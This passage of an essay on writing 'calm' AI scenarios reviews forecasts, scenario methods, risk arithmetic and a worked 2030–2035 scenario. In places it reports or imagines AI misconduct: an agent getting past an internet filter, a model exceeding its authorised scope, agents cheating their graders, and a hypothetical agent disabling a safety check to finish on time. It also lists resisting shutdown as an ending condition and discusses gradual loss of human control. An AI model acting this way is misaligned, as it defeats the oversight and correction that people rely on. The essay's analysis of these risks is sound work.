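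The best defence of Tool AI is that autonomy can be limited by degrees. Regulators could make owners liable for whatever their agents do, or bar agents from holding money and accounts of their own. The work that agents still did could keep growing under either rule, so making the Tool AI scenario more realistic in this way also makes it less able to slow transformation.

### A wish or a forecast?

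Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve drafts of *AI 2040*, criticised it for "selective optimism". Readers can't tell which events the authors expect and which they only hope for. Krier makes a similar complaint, that a lot of detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. The authors reply that they wish they had separated their expectations from their hopes more clearly, and that they published a list of assumptions to help. They also say that writing everything out often showed them that two ideas they liked were inconsistent with each other.

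Alexander explains that in *AI 2040* America makes only good choices, while everybody else behaves as they naturally would, including trying to thwart America. The scenario can therefore be read as a forecast of what follows if one government acts wisely. It also optimistically assumes that the countries in the deal ban the right research and pause at the right moment, although they decide by bargaining power, and that researchers solve the problem of controlling AI in time. As thezvi reports, one critic noted that the plan needs this problem to be hard enough to justify a slowdown but easy enough to solve before the deal unravels. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects it to be too hard and would prefer a complete shutdown. The authors sympathise but think a shutdown would be unstable.

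The AI Futures Project gives the deal a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and a writer who borrows it for a calm scenario should state a probability too. Otherwise the scenario treats a plan that the project thinks will probably not happen as a reason to expect that things will be fine.

### What people chose in 2026

Companies held AI back in 2026, but only briefly and individually. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. It announced a wider pause after an agent got past an internet filter in September. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal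 safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) adds that OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

These decisions cost OpenAI money, so they are evidence that a company will stop when it sees something go wrong. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to go on, and its rivals kept going. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced a new model on 30 September. Anthropic had already weakened its own promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026), it would now do so only if it had a significant lead over competitors. The inspections in *AI 2040* are meant to solve the problem of companies deciding for themselves whether to pause while their rivals keep going.

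In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for joint restraint. He proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that, but neither promise limits the pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

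Governments went less far. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit describes as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Before his September meeting with Xi, Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* had urged the two leaders to agree a treaty. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that they instead agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next due by November. The channel involves no inspections and no limit on anyone's AI, but it could be a first step towards the kind of contact Kokotajlo has in mind, in which hundreds of officials on each side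 talk constantly.

None of this refutes *AI 2040*, in which the president does not act until after the 2028 election. In July 2026 Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that recommending the right thing was worthwhile even if the audience probably would not listen. thezvi expects opinion to shift suddenly, as it did in 2020, when measures that seemed impossible in January became policy within months. Buterin suggests agreeing in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an exceptionally severe pandemic, so that both sceptics and people worried about AI could sign the agreement. thezvi doubts that anyone would keep such a promise, because people have already rushed past several supposed red lines.

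A calm scenario needs a warning large enough to change policy but too small to be a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face was evidently not large enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought there was less than a 50% chance of a disaster with 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage even by 2035, so a scenario in which one brings the two governments together in 2029 depends on an unlikely event.

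## How long such a world could last

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "do not know" what would come after the world they describe. They compare their position to that of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) rejects the *AI 2027* team's call to describe 2035 or 2045. It argues that such scenarios mean something only to people who already expect superintelligence, and that human choices could still produce very different futures. It also points to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, which it considers remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the social effects, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

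This is a good reason not to describe the jobs and laws of 2045. But an author can ask whether such a world would be stable without knowing its details, and the answer matters to anyone planning a pension or a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject a fast takeoff, but that won't reassure a reader who thinks one is possible.

### What would end it

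Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025 with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who wrote the first draft. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to other tasks.

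They also agree that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says that AGI is a moving target, because automated work becomes cheap and people move on to work that machines can't yet do. But strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving on to new work, so this argument supports a scenario without rapid transformation only until such AI arrives.

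High test scores would not show that this period of calm was ending. Both camps thought AI might outscore experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and that at the end of 2029 it might still sometimes fail to book a flight.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. They think their framework might still be useful if strong AGI came gradually by that route, but acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan repeated that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity.

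Neither camp claims that the middle course is permanent. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction in which AI is heading from its speed and scale. Anyone who accepts the direction and disputes only the speed is describing a stage on the way. The camps disagree widely about how long that stage will last. In late 2025, the three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, a bold forecast given that they decline to describe 2035. A year later, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

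### Repeated risk

A small yearly risk of catastrophe adds up. If the hazard rate (the probability of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before) is h every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n years is (1 − h)^n. At 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it for 25 years is 0.99^25, or about 78 percent. If the rate changes from year to year, the overall chance is the product of each year's chance of avoiding catastrophe.

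| Yearly chance of catastrophe | None in 25 years | None in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent throughout | 78% | 61% |
| 5 percent throughout | 28% | 8% |
| 5 percent, halving every five years | 61% | 60% |
| 5 percent, halving every ten years | 44% | 37% |
| 0.5 percent, doubling every ten years | 78% | 20% |

Any constant rate of catastrophe makes one almost certain over a long enough period, but a rate that keeps halving does not. The world in the third row starts out five times as dangerous as the one in the first row, but after about fifty years it is more likely to have survived. The first and last rows look equally safe over 25 years, so a scenario that stops there does little to show whether its calm could last.

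To keep the total risk below 10 percent over 25 years, the annual risk must average less than about 0.42 percent, or one in 240. Experts' median forecasts for rapid AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey work out to less than that, at about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent afterwards.

Calm years are only weak evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose someone considers annual hazards of 5 percent and 0.2 percent equally likely. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should still give the higher figure a 38 percent chance.

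The calm would also end if a rapid transformation began. *AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade. An even chance over ten years works out to about 6.7 percent a year, and at that rate the chance of going 25 years without strong AGI is only 18 percent.

### What could make the danger fall

For such a world to last, something must reduce the yearly risk of catastrophe, and most things that slow growth do not. Bottlenecks and slow adoption limit how quickly AI spreads, but more organisations still give it more access each year, so it has more ways to do harm.

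Slow adoption does give people time to learn from accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Afterwards regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Such learning lowers the hazard if people survive the accidents and the lessons still apply to later AI systems. A circuit breaker works whatever caused the fall, so it remains useful when the trading programs change, but retraining one model to remove a fault may not prevent the same fault in its successor.

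Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That is convincing for a licence or a power supply, but less so for a software filter, which an AI that programs better may get past.

The hazard depends heavily on whether AI keeps getting more capable. If AI stops speeding up its own research, defenders can catch up with existing AI. The hazard could rise if AI begins to build its own successors, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. An agreement to hold AI back reduces the hazard only while it lasts, and the one in *AI 2040* is meant to end around 2040.

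Solving alignment, the problem of making AI act on human intentions, could bring the risk of losing control close to zero for good. Both camps agree that nobody has solved it and that it should not be the only defence. Success would also make rapid transformation more likely, because people could trust AI with almost any job and would lose one of the main reasons to adopt it slowly.

### When slow growth becomes transformation

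Growth also compounds. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 2.5 percent a year overall, which would multiply output by 1.9 over 25 years. Their median for the rapid path, 3.5 percent, would multiply it by 2.4, and 7 percent, the top of their range, would multiply it by 5.4.

These growth rates can be compared with ordinary growth of 2.5 percent a year. At 3.5 percent, an economy grows as much in 25 years as it ordinarily would in 35. At 7 percent, it grows as much as it ordinarily would in nearly 70. If "decades of change within years" means thirty years' growth in ten, the threshold is about 7.7 percent a year. If it means ten years' growth in one, the threshold is 28 percent, close to the usual one for explosive growth. Growth of 3.5 percent is well below both thresholds, but growth of 7 percent is only just below the first and counts as clearly calm only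 under the second, more generous definition.

Output doesn't fully measure how much life changes. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk objects that a change on the scale of electricity feels "pretty abnormal" even if it takes decades. Narayanan's 2026 talk partly supports Mounk's point. In it, he expects people to have fundamentally reorganised work within a couple of decades, and says this stage has not really started even in software engineering.

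When an occupation shrinks more slowly, fewer of its workers are forced out. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. An occupation can shrink at that rate without anyone being dismissed, and after 25 years it will have lost 47 percent of its jobs. If it shrinks by 10 percent a year, it loses about the same share in six years. Most of the people who leave will then have wanted to stay, and the change is a rapid transformation for the occupation's workers.

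### Losing influence without a disaster

A world with steady growth and no disasters could still be on its way to a permanent loss of human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability and without AI systems plotting against anyone.

Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. About 60 percent of American output goes to pay for labour, and household spending then determines most of what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Ideologies have needed living followers, so the most harmful ones tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined.

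If AI does the work better and more cheaply, economies and governments depend less on people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Firms and countries that insist on keeping people in charge would fall behind those that don't. Remedies can also create new forms of the same problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they get it from a state that no longer needs them.

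In the milder version, people stay rich and growth looks strong, but most economic activity doesn't serve their purposes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related path, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe.

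Ordinary statistics might give little warning. In a simple illustrative model used by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only when the last tasks are about to be automated. If labour's share of income fell by half a percentage point a year, it would drop from 60 to 47.5 percent in 25 years, though no single year's decline would look alarming.

Most explanations for why AI won't cause a catastrophe don't rule out a loss of human influence, because that could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Bottlenecks offer some protection. As long as essential work still needs people and has no easy substitute, much of the economy's income goes to the people who do it, and governments need their cooperation. Bottlenecks therefore preserve human influence as well as slowing growth, whereas slow adoption only delays the loss. The protection is weaker if only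 the law reserves the work for people, because they would need political influence to keep the law, and that influence would itself depend on the law.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them. People who feel threatened organise, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may organise more effectively. The European Union also has stronger worker protection and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's ruling party keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the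 same way.

He expects that events could go several ways. A backlash might lead to restrictions on AI, or to open conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people it has displaced. Some of these paths might still end in the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of superintelligence alone provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development.

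Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility, but he somewhat overstates how passive people are in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that whoever resists falls behind competitors and that AI-assisted policing could make protest ineffective. The main disagreement is about whether resistance would succeed, and the historical cases don't settle it. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it.

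His argument that societies can correct their course gives someone writing a calm scenario a reason why the danger might fall. But most of the branches he describes are turbulent, and a revolution that stopped AI would not be a calm outcome. The correction would have to be peaceful and early, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and an army can refuse to fire on a crowd only while its soldiers are human.

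## Methods for building the scenario

After choosing the brakes, a writer still has to join them into one course of events. Most published AI scenarios were built with one of five methods, and the method affects which futures a writer finds, including whether any of them is calm.

### Scoring uncertainties and combining them

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, starts from the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict. For its first set of AI scenarios, developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts, it chose five of these "critical uncertainties" and described two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

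The 2026 edition, the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. The scale covers only what the report treats as plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well ahead of today's. The report gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against each scenario.

One of the five narratives, Augmented Growth, is close to a calm scenario. By 2030, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. It completes projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer, makes few errors and writes all code. The economy booms, but people still direct and review most work, partly because of legal and public expectations and partly because there are too few chips to automate everything. Workers run teams of agents,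 and firms mostly use AI to produce more rather than cut staff, so unemployment stays stable. Robots remain rare outside industry. Dangerous incidents have pushed developers to make AI safer and led allied countries to agree on safety standards, though compliance is hard to verify.

The British "boom" is modest. The economy returns to the growth rates of the early 2000s and could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year.

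A second narrative, Transformation Economy, has the same capability score and almost the same description of the AI, but unemployment reaches recession levels.

| Score out of 5 | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and access to models | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 4 |
| Adoption | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement | 2 | 4 |
| Global cooperation | 5 | 1 |

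Keeping capability the same in both worlds helps the reader see that the calm depends on everything else, above all on whether people stay involved in the work. The method doesn't explain why people would stay involved. The authors scored displacement by judgement, at 2 in one world and 4 in the other, and no calculation connects those scores to wages, prices or the cost of chips.

Augmented Growth also relies on the shortage of chips to slow AI research, limit what firms can deploy and keep workers in their jobs. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 36 times larger after three years, and all three effects could weaken together. The narrative includes some weakening. According to its outlook to 2040, the reasons for keeping people involved may stop applying to more and more occupations, and dangerous systems could spread despite the standards.

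### Yes-or-no questions and a panel of experts

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used a similar table for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). Its researchers listed 25 factors and kept nine that seemed to matter for decisions and not to follow from one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that agents can make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast.

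Nine such questions give 512 possible worlds. The researchers removed worlds that contained implausible pairs or triplets of answers. For instance, they ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because they thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority until it sped up its own development. They grouped the remaining worlds into about ten stories and wrote each one year by year. They then sent drafts to 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, leaving out people who worked in the AI industry. The drafts had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after the feedback the researchers added an ending in which the rivalry continues.

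Two of their choices make a calm scenario with strong AI hard to find. First, they dropped "quick AI uptake" and "job loss" from the nine because they saw both as consequences of capability and competition. The table therefore has no separate place for a world where AI is very capable but people adopt it slowly. The British scenarios also generally assume that better AI brings wider use, with the caveat that it might not. Second, the researchers dropped worlds that they found plausible but less useful to policymakers. They included powerful downloadable models only in stories where someone misuses them, and left out the case where nobody does, though "not because it is unlikely".

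Plateau, from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, is the calmest of the published stories. It rests on four assumptions. Developers run out of good training data, so larger models bring little improvement. Agents lose track during long tasks and learn to cheat the programs that grade them. Firms take years to fit AI into complicated work. Investors stop paying for ever-larger data centres. In one ending, "A bright winter", a giant training run in 2027 disappoints, share prices crash, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and familiar tool. In the other, the run succeeds, hackers strip the safeguards from a downloadable rival model, and cyberattacks overwhelm small firms and local governments.

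Only the slow adoption and the lack of money could restrain an AI that was already highly capable. Progress in 2026 has also not followed the story, in which AI levels off by the end of that year. The Centre for Future Generations concludes that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", but its method left little room for such a scenario.

The numbers attached to these scenarios can mislead too. The researchers chose a starting growth rate for the largest training runs to suit each narrative, from 2.5-fold a year in Plateau to 3.5-fold in the fastest story. They say that such figures describe the stories. A graph of them is therefore not evidence that a story is right.

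### Writing forward

A table describes a scenario at one point in time, so it can hide the fact that no possible path leads there. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead worked forward in time. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They say they were not aiming for a particular outcome, and they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises only after finishing the bad ending. More than 100 people commented on the text.

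Kokotajlo says in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that writing the scenario took five people more than half a year, nearly full time. When the story reached 2027 and became hard to imagine, they stopped writing and ran war games, in which people play governments and companies and decide what to do next. One game produced events that nobody on the team had thought of before. Somebody proposed that advanced AI should design a reliable lie detector, and the players saw that leaders could then check each other's promises, which made a treaty possible. The president also used it to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

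Writing forward is the best of these methods for finding who would interfere with a scenario. Someone who writes "hospitals adopt AI slowly" and then has to write the following year will notice that some patients would go elsewhere.

But its results depend on the starting point. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour war game for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. Most of the more than 30 runs have ended in superintelligence, which is unsurprising from that start and is weak evidence about whether the world will reach it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable series of games that starts with strong AI, slow-moving hospitals and a shortage of electricity. Such a series would be a good way to test a calm scenario, with some players paid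 to try to derail it.

A single detailed timeline also looks more certain than it is. Kokotajlo accepts this and says the probability of exactly this story is extremely small. The team picked 2027 because it was their most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. He hoped other people's scenarios would cover other possible futures, but a contest for them drew only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

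### Working back from a good ending

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran a contest that fixed the ending of a scenario and asked entrants to explain how the world got there. The rules in its *Worldbuilding competition* set the scenario in 2045, when AGI has existed for at least five years and is transforming the world "sector by sector". The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright. Entries had to be plausible but did not have to be probable, and 144 teams from 44 countries took part.

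Each team submitted a timeline with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year from 2022. It also wrote two short stories about a day in someone's life, made a picture, video or piece of music, and answered set questions, including how the world had kept AGI safe and how it had avoided an arms race. One finalist entry, from a joint team that included researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has a central AGI system that deals with people through friendly humanoid "avatars" that work as teachers, doctors and companions (CSER, 2022).

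Readers of the Future of Life Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed whether such a world was possible. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so thought no story could be both plausible and within the rules. Another replied that the rules could fit a slower takeoff, because if "AGI" means the AI that exists when the economy is growing 9 percent a year, more than six years might still pass before runaway growth. That reading makes the rules plausible, but a world growing at 9 percent would not be calm. An organiser said the aim was a future that was interesting "but not too interesting", with most things left much as they are so that only one thing changed at a time.

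Another commenter raised the more general problem that people asked for a good future will "fiddle with the knobs", quietly assuming that AI improves slowly or is easy to control. He compared this to asking in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. People would have written about a virus that spread less easily and vaccines that worked better, and governments that planned around those stories would have chosen the wrong policies. He proposed separating what people can decide from what they can't. A writer may include a very difficult treaty, because people could try to negotiate one, but may not choose a convenient speed for AI progress.

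Writers of calm scenarios are especially prone to choosing assumptions that fit the ending, because the ending is fixed in advance even when nobody says so. Working backwards from the ending is still useful for listing everything that would have to be true. The writer can then mark which items are choices and which are guesses about the world, and replace each convenient guess with the most likely value to see whether the ending still follows.

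### Stories, and characters cleverer than their authors

Fiction needs less preparation. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) collected short "future histories" to check that abstract views about AI, including proposals for safe outcomes, could be made concrete. A participant writes a draft, others criticize its realism, and the author revises it until the objections die down. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gives examples of these objections, such as whether the American government would do something at that point, or why twenty nations would promise each other not to build AI agents, and how.

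The loop catches gaps the author no longer notices, but objections may also die down because everyone in the room shares an assumption. Kokotajlo recalls that some participants wrote dated timelines while others wrote about one person's day in 2035. A story about a single day can avoid hard parts such as explaining how the world got there.

The novelist Vernor Vinge made famous the idea of a technological "singularity", the arrival of beings who surpass people in every intellectual way, after which events are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". His talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) takes seriously the possibility that nobody ever learns to write the necessary software. In this scenario, large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop buying faster chips that they can't use, so chipmakers slow down even though physics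 would let them continue, and research that needs better computers stalls. Vinge called the result the Age of Failed Dreams.

Like AI-Fizzle, this future is calm because the AI is weak. Vinge's method is still worth copying because he follows one cause through a chain of effects that people could look for. He also did not assume that a world without the singularity would be safe. His three longer futures are a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age, and an endless cycle of disasters and recoveries, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. A calm scenario has to account for nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, but most mention neither of those other dangers. Vinge still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

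Anyone writing about AI more capable than people faces a difficulty that science fiction writers met long ago. The editor John W. Campbell rejected Vinge's proposed story about a character of superhuman intelligence, saying that nobody could write it. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls that silly, since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed.

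An author can describe what a more intelligent AI achieves without knowing how, just as anyone can write that a chess program wins without being able to find its moves. Working out the AI's methods would take the same ability the AI has. In a disaster story, the author can leave the method out and write that the AI found a way, but in a calm scenario the author has to claim that there was no way, and the only evidence may be that the author couldn't think of one. It is therefore safer to rely on constraints that don't depend on outwitting the AI, such as a 300,000-case safety trial or a signature required by law. "The AI can't persuade the regulator" is a much weaker claim, because the author would have to rule out arguments they have never heard.

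### A scenario for 2030 to 2035

The following example runs from the start of 2030 to the start of 2035. It draws on all five methods, and its figures are illustrative assumptions, some taken from evidence in earlier sections.

By 2030, AI does 90 percent of cognitive work as well and as reliably as a good professional, at a tenth of the cost, and can work alone for a month. Robots do repetitive jobs in factories and warehouses but can't yet handle building sites or hospital wards.

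**The brakes.** Cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy, so AI could do 30 percent of everything by value. The other limits are these:

| Brake | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between AI's work and the rest |
| Rules | Laws and contracts reserve a fifth of the work AI could do for people, leaving 24 percent of the economy |
| Adoption | AI does 10 percent of that permitted work in 2030, and the odds of using it grow 1.4-fold a year, between the pace of electric motors (1.16) and that of firms trying AI in 2025–26 (1.65) |
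| Changing jobs | Displaced workers find other jobs but produce half as much there as experienced staff |
| Investment | Firms invest along the old trend, because power and building permits are scarce |
| AI research | Each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.23 times as long as the last, starting at six months |
| Control | Agents get limited permissions and short tasks, and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.2 percent |

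**Growth.** By the start of 2035, AI does 37 percent of the permitted work, which is 9 percent of the economy, up from 2.4 percent in 2030. The displaced workers add 4.9 percent to the output of all other work. Under the bottleneck formula, output is 1 ÷ (0.09/10 + 0.91/1.049), or 1.14 times what it would be without AI, compared with 1.035 times in 2030. This is a gain of about 10 percent over five years, or 2 percent a year. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, total growth averages 4 percent a year, rising from 3.2 percent in 2030 to 4.8 percent in 2034. The calculation assumes that displaced workers could join any of the remaining work, which probably overstates their contribution.

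At 4 percent annual growth, the economy would be 22 percent larger after five years, which would feel like a long boom. The next table uses looser assumptions.

| Change | Average growth, percent | Growth in 2034, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| AI costs a hundredth of a professional, not a tenth | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| No work reserved for people | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Displaced workers as productive as experienced staff | 4.7 | 5.8 |
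| Adoption at the pace of firms in 2025–26 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Robots double the share of the economy AI can do | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| No reserved work, productive movers and fast adoption together | 8.2 | 10.6 |

Growth depends heavily on robots and the speed of adoption, but hardly at all on cheaper AI. Changing only the rules, the workers or adoption doesn't raise average growth to 6.1 percent, the rate that would produce thirty years' worth of 2 percent growth in ten years. Changing all three together does, and so do robots alone. Investment is almost as important. If extra data centres and machines doubled AI's contribution, growth would reach 7.7 percent in 2034 with every other constraint still in place. Korinek and colleagues' test with scarcer capital suggests a contribution of roughly that size.

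**Events.** AI's share of all cognitive work rises by about 4 percentage points a year, while only 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. Firms almost stop hiring graduates for office jobs, and in 2031 several governments start to pay for retraining. In 2032 an agent that manages software updates for a payments company switches off a safety check in order to finish on time. Card payments fail across western Europe for four days, at a cost of 40 billion dollars. Engineers can restore the old version by hand because the agent controlled the updates but not the backups. In 2033 the European Union, Britain and the United States require staged updates and a shutdown control that agents can't reach, and they extend the list of decisions that need a human signature. Because of the outage, the rules last until 2035, although businesses complain about them. Smaller incidents nearly double over the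 five years because AI does almost four times as much of the work and its failure rate only halves.

The weakest part of the scenario is the assumption about AI research. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but there is still time for almost six by 2035. At the past rate of about 4.5 points per doubling, AI would gain roughly 26 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The AI of 2035 is therefore much better than the AI described at the start, and the scenario depends on that improvement making AI better at office work without giving robots general skills.

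**What would end it.** Any of these events would take the world out of the scenario:

- Robots start doing varied physical work for less than people's wages.
- The odds of using AI for permitted work grow by more than 1.65-fold a year for two years running.
- Doublings of software efficiency start to take less time than the ones before.
- A large economy abolishes most of its signature rules and its neighbours follow.
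- An AI system outside a test goes on pursuing a goal after its task has ended, and resists being shut down.

If none of them happens, growth peaks at about 5.3 percent around 2036 or 2037 and then slows, because AI is running out of work that people allow it to do.

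## Testing whether the scenario is credible

The details that make a scenario easy to picture also make it less likely, because each one is something else that has to happen. Readers tend to think these details make it more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. Some judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. A break that comes with an invasion can't be likelier than a break with or without one, but the forecasters' average was 0.47 percent for the version with the invasion, which gave them a reason for the break, and 0.14 percent for the plain one.

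The payments outage in the worked scenario has the same effect. It explains why voters still support signature rules in 2035, so the rules seem more likely to last. But the chance that the rules last because of an outage in 2032 is lower than the chance that they last for any reason.

Experts who write scenarios can also persuade themselves that those scenarios are likely. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports exercises in which specialists worked through several possible futures for a country in detail. Each future came to seem more likely to them, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts, who usually forecast better than their colleagues.

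An author can correct for this by writing rival futures in as much detail as the favoured one, then scaling the probabilities to total 100 percent. For example, estimates of 40 percent for calm, 50 for rapid transformation without catastrophe and 30 for catastrophe become 33, 42 and 25.

### Links and backups

If a calm scenario needs six conditions, and each has an 85 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 0.85^6, or 38 percent. The scenario is then more likely to fail than to hold, even if its author is fairly confident of each condition.

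Having several brakes can also make slow growth more likely. Suppose any one of three brakes would be enough to keep growth slow, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of holding. All three would then fail 12.5 percent of the time, so the chance of slow growth would be 87.5 percent.

That figure falls if the brakes share a weakness. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out good or bad at removing obstacles, and each brake has a 10 percent chance of holding if AI is good at it and a 90 percent chance if AI is bad at it. Each brake still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one holds drops to 64 percent. If all three always hold or fail together, the chance is 50 percent, the same as with one brake.

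A single advance could weaken many of the constraints usually expected to slow AI's effects. An AI that learned new jobs as quickly as a person could help firms reorganise, design better robots and find new research ideas, so three of these constraints might disappear in the same year. But parents who want a human teacher for their children would probably still want one.

A scenario that needs every condition to hold is more likely if the conditions are correlated. If each of the six conditions has a 95 percent chance of holding in one kind of world and a 75 percent chance in another, and the two worlds are equally likely, the chance that all six hold is 46 percent. It would be 38 percent if the conditions were independent and each had an 85 percent chance. But correlation also makes the other conditions more likely to fail when one does, so the outcome may be much less calm than the author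 would expect from testing one failure at a time.

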